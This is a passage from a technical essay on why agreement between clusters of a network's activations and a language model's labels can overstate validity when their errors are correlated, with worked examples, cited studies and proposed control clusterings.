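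Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, used the same inequality to explain how two classifiers can train each other on unlabelled data. If the classifiers are conditionally independent and agree closely, both must be highly informative about the true categories.

The inequality holds for mutual information in bits but not for NMI, which also depends on the entropies. Suppose passages cover four equally common topics, two in law and two in chemistry, and the labeller correctly reports only "law" or "chemistry". Two clusters that separate the fields perfectly provide 1 bit about the labels and 1 bit about the topics. But their NMI is 1 with the labels and 0.667 with the topics, so NMI with the labels overstates how well the clusters match the topics, even though the labeller made no mistakes.

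### One thousand passages

We can calculate the effect of shared mistakes in a simple hypothetical case. Suppose 500 passages are about law and 500 are about chemistry. The clusters and the labels each match the topic for 800 of the 1,000 passages, and each source's mistakes are split evenly between the two topics. The validity of the clusters is then fixed at 0.278 bits, and only the number of mistakes they share with the labels varies.

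Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study how often two language models accept the same false claim. They use a standard formula that works for any two sources with error rates *p₁* and *p₂* whose errors have correlation *ρ*:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In this example, both sources have an error rate of 0.2, so both are wrong on a share 0.04 + 0.16*ρ* of the passages. With only two topics, they agree whenever both are wrong, so the total share on which they agree is 0.68 + 0.32*ρ*.

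| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Agree | *I(C;L)* | *I(C;L\|Y)* | *I(C;Y\|L)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (no shared mistakes) | 0 | 600 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.322 |
| 0 (independent) | 40 | 680 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |
| 0.375 | 100 | 800 | 0.278 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 0.39 | 102 | 805 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| 1 (identical mistakes) | 200 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0 |

The score is about a third of the clusters' validity when errors are independent and more than three times their validity when errors are identical, although the clusters and labels are no more accurate. Dependence doesn't always inflate the score. In the first row, where the two sources never make the same mistake, *I(C;L|Y)* is positive, but *I(C;Y|L)* is much larger.

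When the clusters and the labels are each right on 80% of passages, the score equals the validity if their errors have a correlation of 0.375. They then agree with each other on 80% of passages, and each shares half of its mistakes with the other. This correlation falls as the sources become less accurate, from 0.44 if both are right 90% of the time to 0.29 at 70% and 0.17 at 60%. Shared errors are therefore most likely to make the score overstate the validity when an attribute is hard to recognise.

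A correlation near 0.39 is plausible for language models. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 between pairs of models when they read the models' verdicts from their activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong.

### Why the table can't settle it

Suppose the researcher finds that clusters and labels agree on 800 of the 1,000 passages, in the pattern 400, 100, 100, 400. At least five explanations fit this table exactly:

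| Explanation | Clusters right | Labels right | Validity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clusters are perfect | 100% | 80% | 1.000 |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0.492 |
| The labels are perfect | 80% | 100% | 0.278 |
| Equally accurate, errors correlated at 0.375 | 80% | 80% | 0.278 |
| Both follow length, which is unrelated to topic | 50% | 50% | 0 |

More passages wouldn't help, since all five explanations predict the same table however large the sample is.

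Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They want to estimate what share of texts truly belongs to a category, such as toxic comments, from several language models' yes-or-no answers. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, the answers are compatible with every share from 0 to 1. This is because the models might give the same pattern of answers to toxic and harmless comments, in which case their answers contain no information about toxicity. Chen and colleagues also show that a 95% confidence interval that is valid in all such cases must cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

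Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" verdicts as harmless ones doesn't rule out useless answers, because the two numbers could still be equal. Chen and colleagues get useful limits only from outside information, such as a measured minimum for how often a labeller recognises true cases.

Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid the problem by pairing claims so that exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The researcher can count such cases without labels, knowing only that one claim in each pair is false. The method misses the mistake if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

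### Judging accuracy from agreement

Clusters and labels can be treated as two observers classifying the same passages, a problem medical statisticians have studied for decades. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) counts five unknowns when two observers give yes-or-no answers: two error rates for each observer and the true share of positive cases. A two-by-two table with a fixed total contains only three independent numbers, so it can't determine all five. With three observers, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so one can estimate everything if the observers' errors are independent given the true answer.

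*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a widely used method for estimating observers' error rates when the true categories are unknown. The method starts with a guess at each item's true category, estimates every observer's error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps. Walter and Irwig describe its use on five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

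A natural idea is therefore to add a second language-model labeller. For two equally common categories and symmetric, independent errors, let *a_{C1}*, *a_{C2}* and *a_{12}* be the shares of items on which the clusters agree with labeller 1, the clusters agree with labeller 2, and the labellers agree with each other. The accuracy of the clusters, *q_C*, then follows from

$$(2q_C-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{C1}-1)(2a_{C2}-1)}{2a_{12}-1}$$

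If all three sources are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, each pair agrees on 68% of items, and the formula correctly estimates each source's accuracy at 80%. If the two labellers instead make identical mistakes, they agree on everything, and the formula estimates accuracy at 68% for the clusters and 100% for the labellers. If the errors of all three pairs are correlated at 0.39, the formula estimates every source's accuracy at 89%.

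Walter and Irwig warn that positively correlated errors make observers look more accurate than they are, and that an observer can seem less skilled only because the others share mistakes. In one of their examples, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The second reader missed an estimated 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the others. That reader may have been worse, but Walter and Irwig note that shared errors between the other two could also explain the results.

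Asking the same labeller repeatedly is even less useful. Zhang and Martinez (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven language models, with ten ratings per item. A statistical model that assumed independent errors underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Ding (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026) found that agreement among 50 answers from one model only weakly predicted whether the most common answer was correct.

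Zhang and Martinez did better with a model that also estimates the correlation between ratings. Five ratings per item are almost always enough for this model. Their result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' proof because the model assumes a particular form of dependence. The model fails when the correlation is 1, since further ratings then add no information. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) models groups of classifiers that can share a hidden influence besides the truth, and notes that the data in general don't determine such a model uniquely.

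### How plausible conditional independence is

Machine learning researchers have also relied on the independence assumption. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) trained two classifiers to recognise university course pages, one on the words of each page and the other on the words of links pointing to it. Each classifier then labelled new pages for the other to learn from. The theory assumes that page words and link words are independent among course pages, and also among other pages. This assumption seems reasonable because different people usually write the page and the links.

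But Blum and Mitchell say their own theorem shows why this is "not really so plausible after all". If the assumption held exactly, page words and link words could always agree on only one non-trivial split of the pages, the one between course pages and other pages. In reality, pages differ in many other ways that show up in both kinds of words. For example, both might reveal which university a page belongs to.

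Passages also differ in language, length, style and subject at once, and both a network and a labeller can respond to all of these. Exact conditional independence is therefore unlikely for any single attribute, so in practice the size of the dependence is what matters.

Blum and Mitchell's method worked well anyway. With 12 labelled pages to start from, training on unlabelled pages cut the combined classifier's error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%. Those 12 labels linked the categories to their names, which a clustering doesn't do. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that even under exact independence, unlabelled data can identify the categories but not which name belongs to which.

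### Shared method in psychology

Psychologists face the same problem when two tests of a personality trait agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. The difference is one of degree, and comparing activations with a language model's labels falls somewhere between the two, closer to reliability if the labeller belongs to the same family as the network under study.

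A test score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Two tests can therefore agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method. To separate these causes, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. In one of their examples, classmates rated children on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the children also took a word-association test for the same traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings and the test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings seem to have reflected the method much more than the four traits.

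Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest. Similarly, a researcher who claims that clusters follow anger should have the labeller classify the same emails by other attributes, such as urgency and formality. If the clusters agree with all three sets of labels about equally well, they don't match anger specifically. This wouldn't prove bias, since angry emails may really be more urgent. Campbell and Fiske accept that researchers can often show only relative validity, meaning agreement about a trait beyond what the shared method explains.

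### What makes agreement circular for each claim

Researchers use agreement to support four claims: (a) the clusters sort inputs by an attribute, (b) the network represents the attribute beyond surface wording, (c) the network uses the clusters, and (d) one clustering method is better than another.

For claim (a), agreement is circular if it comes from mistakes that the labeller and the clustering share. The labeller's accuracy limits how much these mistakes can raise the score. Perfect labels are identical to the true attribute, so *I(C;L)* equals *I(C;Y)*. If the labels in the 1,000-passage example were right 95% of the time, the clusters could share at most 50 mistakes with them, and the score could be no higher than 0.390 bits, compared with a validity of 0.278. At the same accuracy, two equal-sized clusters unrelated to topic could score at most 0.007 bits.

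Claim (b) can fail even with a perfect labeller, as in the earlier example where "molar" and "plaintiff" gave away the topic. Let *W* be what the surface wording provides, such as a clustering of the passages by word counts. Claim (b) is about *I(C;Y|W)*, the information about *Y* that the network's clusters add to *W*, which is 0 if they copy *W*. The researcher has to define wording narrowly, because the complete text in order would determine the activations, and the clusters could then add nothing to it.

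Claim (c) requires a different kind of evidence, because a network can compute information that its later layers don't use. Suppose one direction in the activations separates law from chemistry perfectly. The clusters would agree with the labels equally well whether every later layer used that direction or none did. Agreement is therefore circular for claim (c) whenever a researcher treats the presence of information in the activations as evidence that the network uses it.

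### How the worse method can win

For claim (d), the amount of error a method shares with the labeller matters less than how much that amount differs between methods. Suppose a labeller is right about 80% of the 1,000 passages, and a researcher compares two clusterings. Method A is right for 850 passages, and its errors are independent of the labeller's. Method B is right for only 750 and shares 120 mistakes with the labeller, a correlation of 0.40 between their errors. Method B might cluster text embeddings from the labeller's model family.

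| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages matching the topic | 850 | 750 |
| Validity, *I(C;Y)* | 0.390 | 0.189 |
| Mistakes shared with the labeller | 30 | 120 |
| Passages matching the label | 710 | 790 |
| Score, *I(C;L)* | 0.131 | 0.259 |

Method B scores almost twice as high as method A, although its validity is less than half of A's. The two methods would score the same if B shared only 80 mistakes with the labeller, a correlation of 0.17.

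With more than two categories, the worse method can score higher even if all errors are independent. In the earlier example of four topics in law and chemistry, suppose the labeller always gets the field right but picks one of its two topics at random. One method forms two clusters that separate the fields perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information about the topics and 1 bit about the labels. Another forms four clusters that get the exact topic right 85% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other three. It gives 1.15 bits about the topics but only 0.53 about the labels. Both scores stay within the bound, but the second method ranks lower because the labeller can't tell apart two topics in the same field. A researcher comparing methods therefore needs a labeller that can make the same distinctions as the clusters.

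### When a shared tendency is real structure

One objection is that a tendency shared by the network and the labeller may reflect a real pattern in the data rather than a bias. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, whatever their design or training data. If two systems both group emails in an unexpected way, they might be responding to a pattern that the researcher missed.

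The term *I(C;L|Y)* includes any agreement that the target attribute doesn't explain, which may or may not come from shared errors. Suppose the target attribute is law versus chemistry, but both clusters and labels correctly separate four topics, two in each field. The score is then 2 bits and the validity is 1 bit. The extra bit comes from real differences between topics within each field.

The objection can also seem to hold when the reference labels are wrong. Suppose the clusters and the language model's labels are both perfect, but human annotators got 100 of the 1,000 passages wrong. The clusters and the model's labels would both appear to be 90% accurate when measured against the annotators' labels, and to make identical mistakes. Someone who reread those 100 passages carefully would find that the mistakes were the annotators'.

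In both cases, the defence depends on separate evidence that the shared tendency follows something real. Convergence alone is weaker evidence, because models can become similar for other reasons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks were more similar to each other than trained networks were, so much of the similarity seems to come from their common architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models of similar design resembled each other more than they resembled a model of a different design by one measure. A second measure did not show this difference, and the study leaves open whether its results reflect shared training data or something deeper. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported similarity may be spurious correlation.

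*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that Gröger and colleagues found that several trends towards greater similarity largely disappeared after they corrected for chance. But agreement between models on which items are close neighbours still increased with model size.

Even complete convergence on the structure of the world wouldn't show that a cluster follows anger, because an accurate model of the world would represent an email's length as well as its author's mood. The hypothesis makes it more likely that a shared tendency corresponds to something real, but we still wouldn't know what.

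The objection is circular if the researcher redefines the target attribute as whatever the clusters and labels have in common. If the researcher sets *Y* equal to *L*, for example, then *I(C;L)* equals *I(C;Y)* by definition, so the score could never be too high. Campbell and Fiske observe that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with every statement distorts a test of honesty, but it is the trait that a test of acquiescence measures. Similarly, a preference for grouping emails by length is a bias if the claim is about anger, but is the correct result if the claim is about length. A researcher can change the claim after seeing the results, but then needs new evidence for the new claim.

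That evidence should come from somewhere other than the text. Suppose a company knows which customers closed their accounts within a month of writing. If customers whose emails fall in the "angry" cluster left more often than others who wrote emails of the same length, the clusters reflect something real besides length, though it might be disappointment rather than anger.

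## Evidence that language models and clusters share biases

How much shared mistakes distort a real score depends on how often a network's clusters and a labeller make the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but researchers have measured whether language models make the same mistakes as each other, whether a labeller's mistakes fall mostly in particular clusters, and whether different networks place the same items close together.

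### Language models pick the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks.

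Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement between models' errors, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and any model that errs picks one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 54% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimated from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question.

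For scoring clusters, though, it doesn't matter whether a shared mistake comes from similar training or from the items themselves. In either case, conditional independence fails if some items in a category mislead both the labeller and the clustering.

The leaderboard study also used regression to find which models agree most on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two models one standard deviation above average, while a shared developer adds only 2 points. So although a more accurate labeller makes fewer mistakes, other accurate models are more likely to make the same ones.

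Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers for no known reason. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

In another test, the study used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each model used as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The overstatement was especially large for models from the same developer. Researchers who rank clusterings by agreement with a language model's labels are also using those labels as an answer key.

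### Effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated language models' errors were on a labelling task. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. The models erred on 28 to 36% of the pairs. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

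Kohli converts this correlation into a number of effective votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as that of the whole panel. If *k* judges have errors with variance *σ²* and average correlation *φ*, the variance of their average error is (*σ²*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). For *n* independent judges it would be *σ²*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

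Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/*φ* (about 2.6), where *φ* is the correlation. By the same formula, a clustering and a labeller with errors correlated at 0.39 would count as 1.44 independent sources instead of 2.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and this answer was right for 290 of them (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right about 99.98% of the time. On another 22 pairs, all nine models were wrong but didn't all choose the same wrong answer. When all nine models were wrong, about half of the errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although people chose this answer for only 16.5% of all pairs.

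People seem to be more independent than the models. Kohli estimates that ten people provide 5.8 effective votes on these sentence pairs and 4.0 to 4.8 on two similar datasets, compared with 2.4 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the "correct" answer is the majority view of the same people. If the models jointly disagree with that majority for a good reason, they all count as wrong. The human figure also comes from drawing ten labels at random for each pair, which ignores any habits that two people share.

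Ambiguous sentences explain only a small part of the models' correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still provided only 2.7 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised their average correlation, to 0.46.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation could come from the events themselves, because two forecasters who both give an unpredictable event a 50% chance will have identical errors whatever happens. The correlations from labelling tasks are a safer guide to what happens when a language model labels text.

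### Choosing a labeller from another family

In Kohli's data, choosing a labeller from a different developer than the network under study would have done little to avoid shared mistakes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same one. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, only two pairs shared a developer, so these data can't give a precise estimate of how much switching developers helps.

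Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) compared more models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* and detected no family effect. They gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that one can only estimate roughly, and measured errors in powers of ten. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so averaging removed nearly all the random variation between answers. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. With this common trend removed, the models' average errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method.

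The cause of the models' shared error was not identified. The models may have learned from similar text, the questions may be misleading, or the answer key may contain mistakes. The answer key is probably not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

The same experiment shows why repeated answers can look more independent than they are. Within a question, one answer's deviation from the model's average barely predicted another's. But across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, because all of that model's answers to a question shifted in the same direction. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Conditional independence concerns correlation across the items in a category, so a labeller can violate it even if its repeated answers to each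 item vary independently.

Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were more correlated within a model family than across families, but that mixing families had little practical benefit. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true claims from false ones. With one type of probe, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Both probes accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models shared a family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families. The number of shared mistakes depends on accuracy as well as correlation, so using a labeller from another family can easily fail to reduce them if that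 labeller is less accurate.

Tieman and Markou tried to predict two models' shared mistakes from how differently they write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together rather than separately. They then removed the savings that answer length and character frequency could explain. Models whose answers had less structure in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning.

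Differences in meaning had no such benefit once Tieman and Markou held the compression measure fixed. Two models can therefore give open-ended answers with quite different meanings and still make the same mistakes when choosing a category.

### Mistakes that follow clusters

Mistakes that labellers share would do less harm if they were spread evenly across the clusters. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, tested this on five collections of research papers and Wikipedia articles with known categories. GPT-3.5 assigned each text a category. Separately, a network called GraphMAE2 learned to represent the texts from their content and the links between them, without seeing any categories. Thapaliya and colleagues then used k-means to group this network's vectors into twice as many clusters as there were categories.

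They then compared GPT-3.5's accuracy across clusters while holding the true category fixed. In DBLP, a collection of computer science papers, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers about databases, but its accuracy on them was 81.0% in one cluster and 21.6% in another. Under conditional independence, it would have been equally accurate in every cluster, apart from random variation.

Accuracy can vary a lot between small clusters by chance. If GPT-3.5 had a 65% chance of being right on every paper, and eight clusters each held 20 database papers, the best and worst clusters would differ by about 30 percentage points on average. Thapaliya and colleagues therefore calculated an F-statistic, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation expected by chance. It should be about 1 if mistakes depend only on the true category. It averaged between 15 and 125 in the five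 collections, and 1.1 in a control where they had generated the mistakes from the category alone.

This is direct evidence against conditional independence between a labeller and clusters made from a trained network's vectors. However, the network wasn't a language model, and the effect varied widely across collections. In PubMed, a collection of medical papers, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst clusters for a category averaged 14 percentage points. In the other four collections, the average gap was 55 to 71 points.

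GPT-3.5 is an old model, so Thapaliya and colleagues repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4-mini. They report that its mistakes were still uneven across clusters in the Wikipedia articles and in CiteSeer, another collection of papers, where its overall accuracy was only 65%. They describe its labels for PubMed and DBLP as close to clean, which seems generous for DBLP, where 23% were wrong. A newer labeller can reduce the problem, but a researcher can't assume it has done so for a particular set of categories.

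Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, found a similar pattern in search results. They compared human judgements of whether a passage is relevant to a query with those of four language models, including GPT-4o, across 97 queries and about 20,600 judgements. They clustered embeddings of the query-passage pairs and calculated agreement between people and models within each cluster. For some queries, agreement was very high in one cluster and close to zero in another.

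The models wrongly rejected some passages for these queries and wrongly accepted others. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, people had accepted passages about breathing machines, but the models rejected them. The models also sometimes accepted passages about financial terminals for a query about axon terminals, which are parts of nerve cells.

These examples help explain how mistakes come to depend on meaning, but the clusters are weaker evidence against conditional independence than those of Thapaliya and colleagues. Mohtadi and Demartini tried 19 instructions for the embedding model and kept the one whose clusters best matched the human labels, so some clusters contain mostly relevant passages and others mostly irrelevant ones. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 30% of relevant passages and wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant ones, regardless of the cluster. It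 would agree with people on 70% of a cluster of relevant passages and 95% of a cluster of irrelevant ones, even though its mistakes were conditionally independent of the clusters. Thapaliya and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing clusters within each true category.

Ali's (2026) result in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* is compatible with theirs, though the two may seem to conflict. If models lack particular pieces of knowledge, questions that need the same piece should be right or wrong together. Ali found little sign of this across 24 models. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali's test looks at correlations between questions, which don't reflect how hard each question is on average. If every model does badly on a whole cluster of questions, accuracy is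 low in that cluster even when no two questions in it are correlated.

Ali also found that a single model's mistakes became correlated across questions when the questions shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Labeling texts this way can create patterns in the mistakes that have nothing to do with the texts. Varying the worked examples and the order of the categories would make such patterns less likely.

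### Why the location of mistakes matters

A labeller's uneven mistakes can raise or lower the agreement score. Suppose a collection has 200 database papers and 200 machine learning papers. One cluster contains 150 database papers and 50 machine learning papers, and the other has the reverse. The clusters match the true categories for 300 of the 400 papers, which gives 0.189 bits of information about those categories. The labeller gets every machine learning paper right but labels 40 database papers as machine learning, so it is right 90% of the time.

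| Location of the 40 mislabelled papers | Papers whose cluster and label match | Agreement, *I(C;L)*, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the database papers | 280 | 0.125 |
| All in the cluster of mostly machine learning papers | 340 | 0.422 |
| All in the cluster of mostly database papers | 260 | 0.069 |

If the labeller mislabels the same papers that the clustering misplaced, as could happen with database papers that use machine learning vocabulary, the score is more than twice the clusters' validity. If it instead mislabels papers that the clustering placed correctly, the score falls to about a third of the validity. The labeller's overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

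Data from Thapaliya and colleagues suggest that mislabelled texts often resemble texts with the label they wrongly received. The researchers compared each text's label with the labels of its neighbours, meaning texts that were linked to it or had similar content. In PubMed, a mislabelled paper had the same label as 67% of its neighbours on average, compared with 87% for a correctly labelled one. In CiteSeer, the figures were 25% and 79%, so a mislabelled paper there had, on average, a different label from most of its neighbours.

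A whole cluster can also receive the same wrong label. In Cora, another collection of papers, one cluster consisted almost entirely of a single category, and GPT-3.5 mislabelled every paper in it. Yet it nearly always gave these papers the same label as their neighbours. A researcher who saw only GPT-3.5's labels would find the cluster very coherent and give it the wrong name.

### Networks that agree on neighbours

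The labeller and the network under study are usually different models, so they might represent texts differently and therefore make different mistakes. Gröger and colleagues provide some evidence that different networks place the same items near each other. They compared language models with vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images with matching text. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counted how many were the same. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours.

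Correcting for chance hardly changed the correlation between shared neighbours and the language model's capability, which stayed near 0.85. For a common measure of global similarity, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation with capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. More capable models agreed more on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

Shared neighbourhoods matter for clustering because many algorithms group neighbours. Leiden, for example, can look for communities in a graph that links each item to its nearest neighbours, so its clusters depend directly on those neighbours. K-means depends more on distances, which Gröger and colleagues found the networks did not share. Ten neighbours are also only 1% of 1,024 items, so two networks could agree on each item's neighbours and still divide the items into different large clusters. Shared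 neighbourhoods are therefore a stronger reason to expect similar groups when the clusters are small.

Gröger and colleagues paired language models with vision and video models, whereas a labeller and the network it judges are often both language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares 14 language models from eight families on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. On average, two models shared 65% of their five nearest neighbours on problems that few models solved, and 58% on problems that most solved. These figures are not corrected for chance, but chance would give less than 3%. Models that could only tell the four kinds of problem apart would share about 10%, assuming equal numbers of each kind.

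A labeller from another company and the network under study may therefore treat many of the same texts as similar. Supporters of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would say this is because the texts really are similar.

The simplest version of this view predicts the most similarity where models get things right, which is hard to reconcile with the higher overlap on problems that most models failed. But in mathematics, a global measure showed more similarity on the problems that most models solved. Difficult problems may also be worded more alike, which would bring them closer together in every model.

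Similar activations don't guarantee similar answers either. *Convergence Without Understanding* found slightly higher global similarity when two models gave different answers (0.95) than when they gave the same answer (0.91). Shared neighbourhoods make shared mistakes possible, but we have to measure the mistakes to know whether the models share them.

### The unmeasured link

None of these studies measures whether a labeller's mistakes correlate with those of a clustering of a language model's activations. The claim that the two share mistakes is an inference from these findings.

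The closest measurement comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who compared errors in 15 models' text answers with errors made by probes that read the models' activations. Errors in the text answers had an average correlation of 0.25 between models. With one probing method, the correlation was 0.28, which is not clearly different. With another, it was 0.12 higher than for text, partly because the probes had been trained on the same examples. Training them on separate examples lowered the correlation by 0.04. Reading a model's activations instead of its answers therefore didn't make its errors more independent of another model's.

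Scoring clusters compares one model's activations with another model's text answers, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared activations with activations and text with text. They also trained their probes on correct answers, while clustering tends to group examples by whatever property is most prominent in the activations. If the labeller's answers depend on that property, the clustering could share more mistakes with the labeller than a probe would. Otherwise, it might share very few.

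## Control clusterings from plain text and from untrained networks

A researcher can find out how much of a score comes from wording by making a control clustering. They group the same items into the same number of clusters without using the trained network's internals, then score the result against the same labels. If clustering by activations gives an AMI of 0.40 and clustering by word counts gives 0.35, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that the network adds anything to the wording.

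The control should go through the same steps as the activations. Goudarzi and colleagues did this with word statistics and found that they matched topic better than the activations did (0.38 against 0.10). Those steps used the silhouette score to choose between 5 and 12 clusters, so the two clusterings may have had different numbers of clusters. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not a fourfold difference. If the researcher searched many layers for the best score, the control should get a similar search. To get a confidence interval for the difference in scores, the researcher should resample the same documents for both clusterings.

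### Word counts and length

The simplest control uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. *LLM-MemCluster* (2025), a study of text clustering, uses k-means on these weighted counts as its traditional baseline. If clusters of the activations score no higher than clusters of the word counts, the agreement doesn't support claim (b), that the network represents the attribute beyond surface wording, but claim (a) can still hold.

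Clustering by length alone is even cruder, but it can cast doubt on claim (a). In the customer email example, it would score as high as clustering by activations, so the researcher would see that the clusters might have nothing to do with anger.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries four text-only inputs for recognising unsafe prompts: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters. It uses the best of these, the character sequences, as its baseline, which is good practice because a weak control makes the network look better than it is.

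Most published comparisons of this kind test label-trained probes rather than clusterings. They show that a classifier given only the words can often match much of a probe's accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description expressed. A classifier using only word counts was 54.6% accurate, and guessing would give 10%, so word counts alone gave 45 of the probe's 54 percentage points above chance.

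The same study also assigned each text to the emotion whose average activation was nearest, which is closer to what k-means does. This method was right only 52.1% of the time. A trained probe can pick out the few directions that carry emotion, whereas k-means weighs every direction in which the activations vary. A probe's lead over word counts may therefore disappear when a researcher clusters the same activations.

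How well word counts predict a label depends on the attribute. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic comments and for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Word counts did worse on sentiment, where they can miss that "not bad" is praise. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering or overly agreeable answers beat word counts by only 0.01 to 0.03 in one model and 0.03 to 0.08 in another. Researchers therefore need to run the word-count control on their own labels and texts.

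### Word meanings and text embeddings

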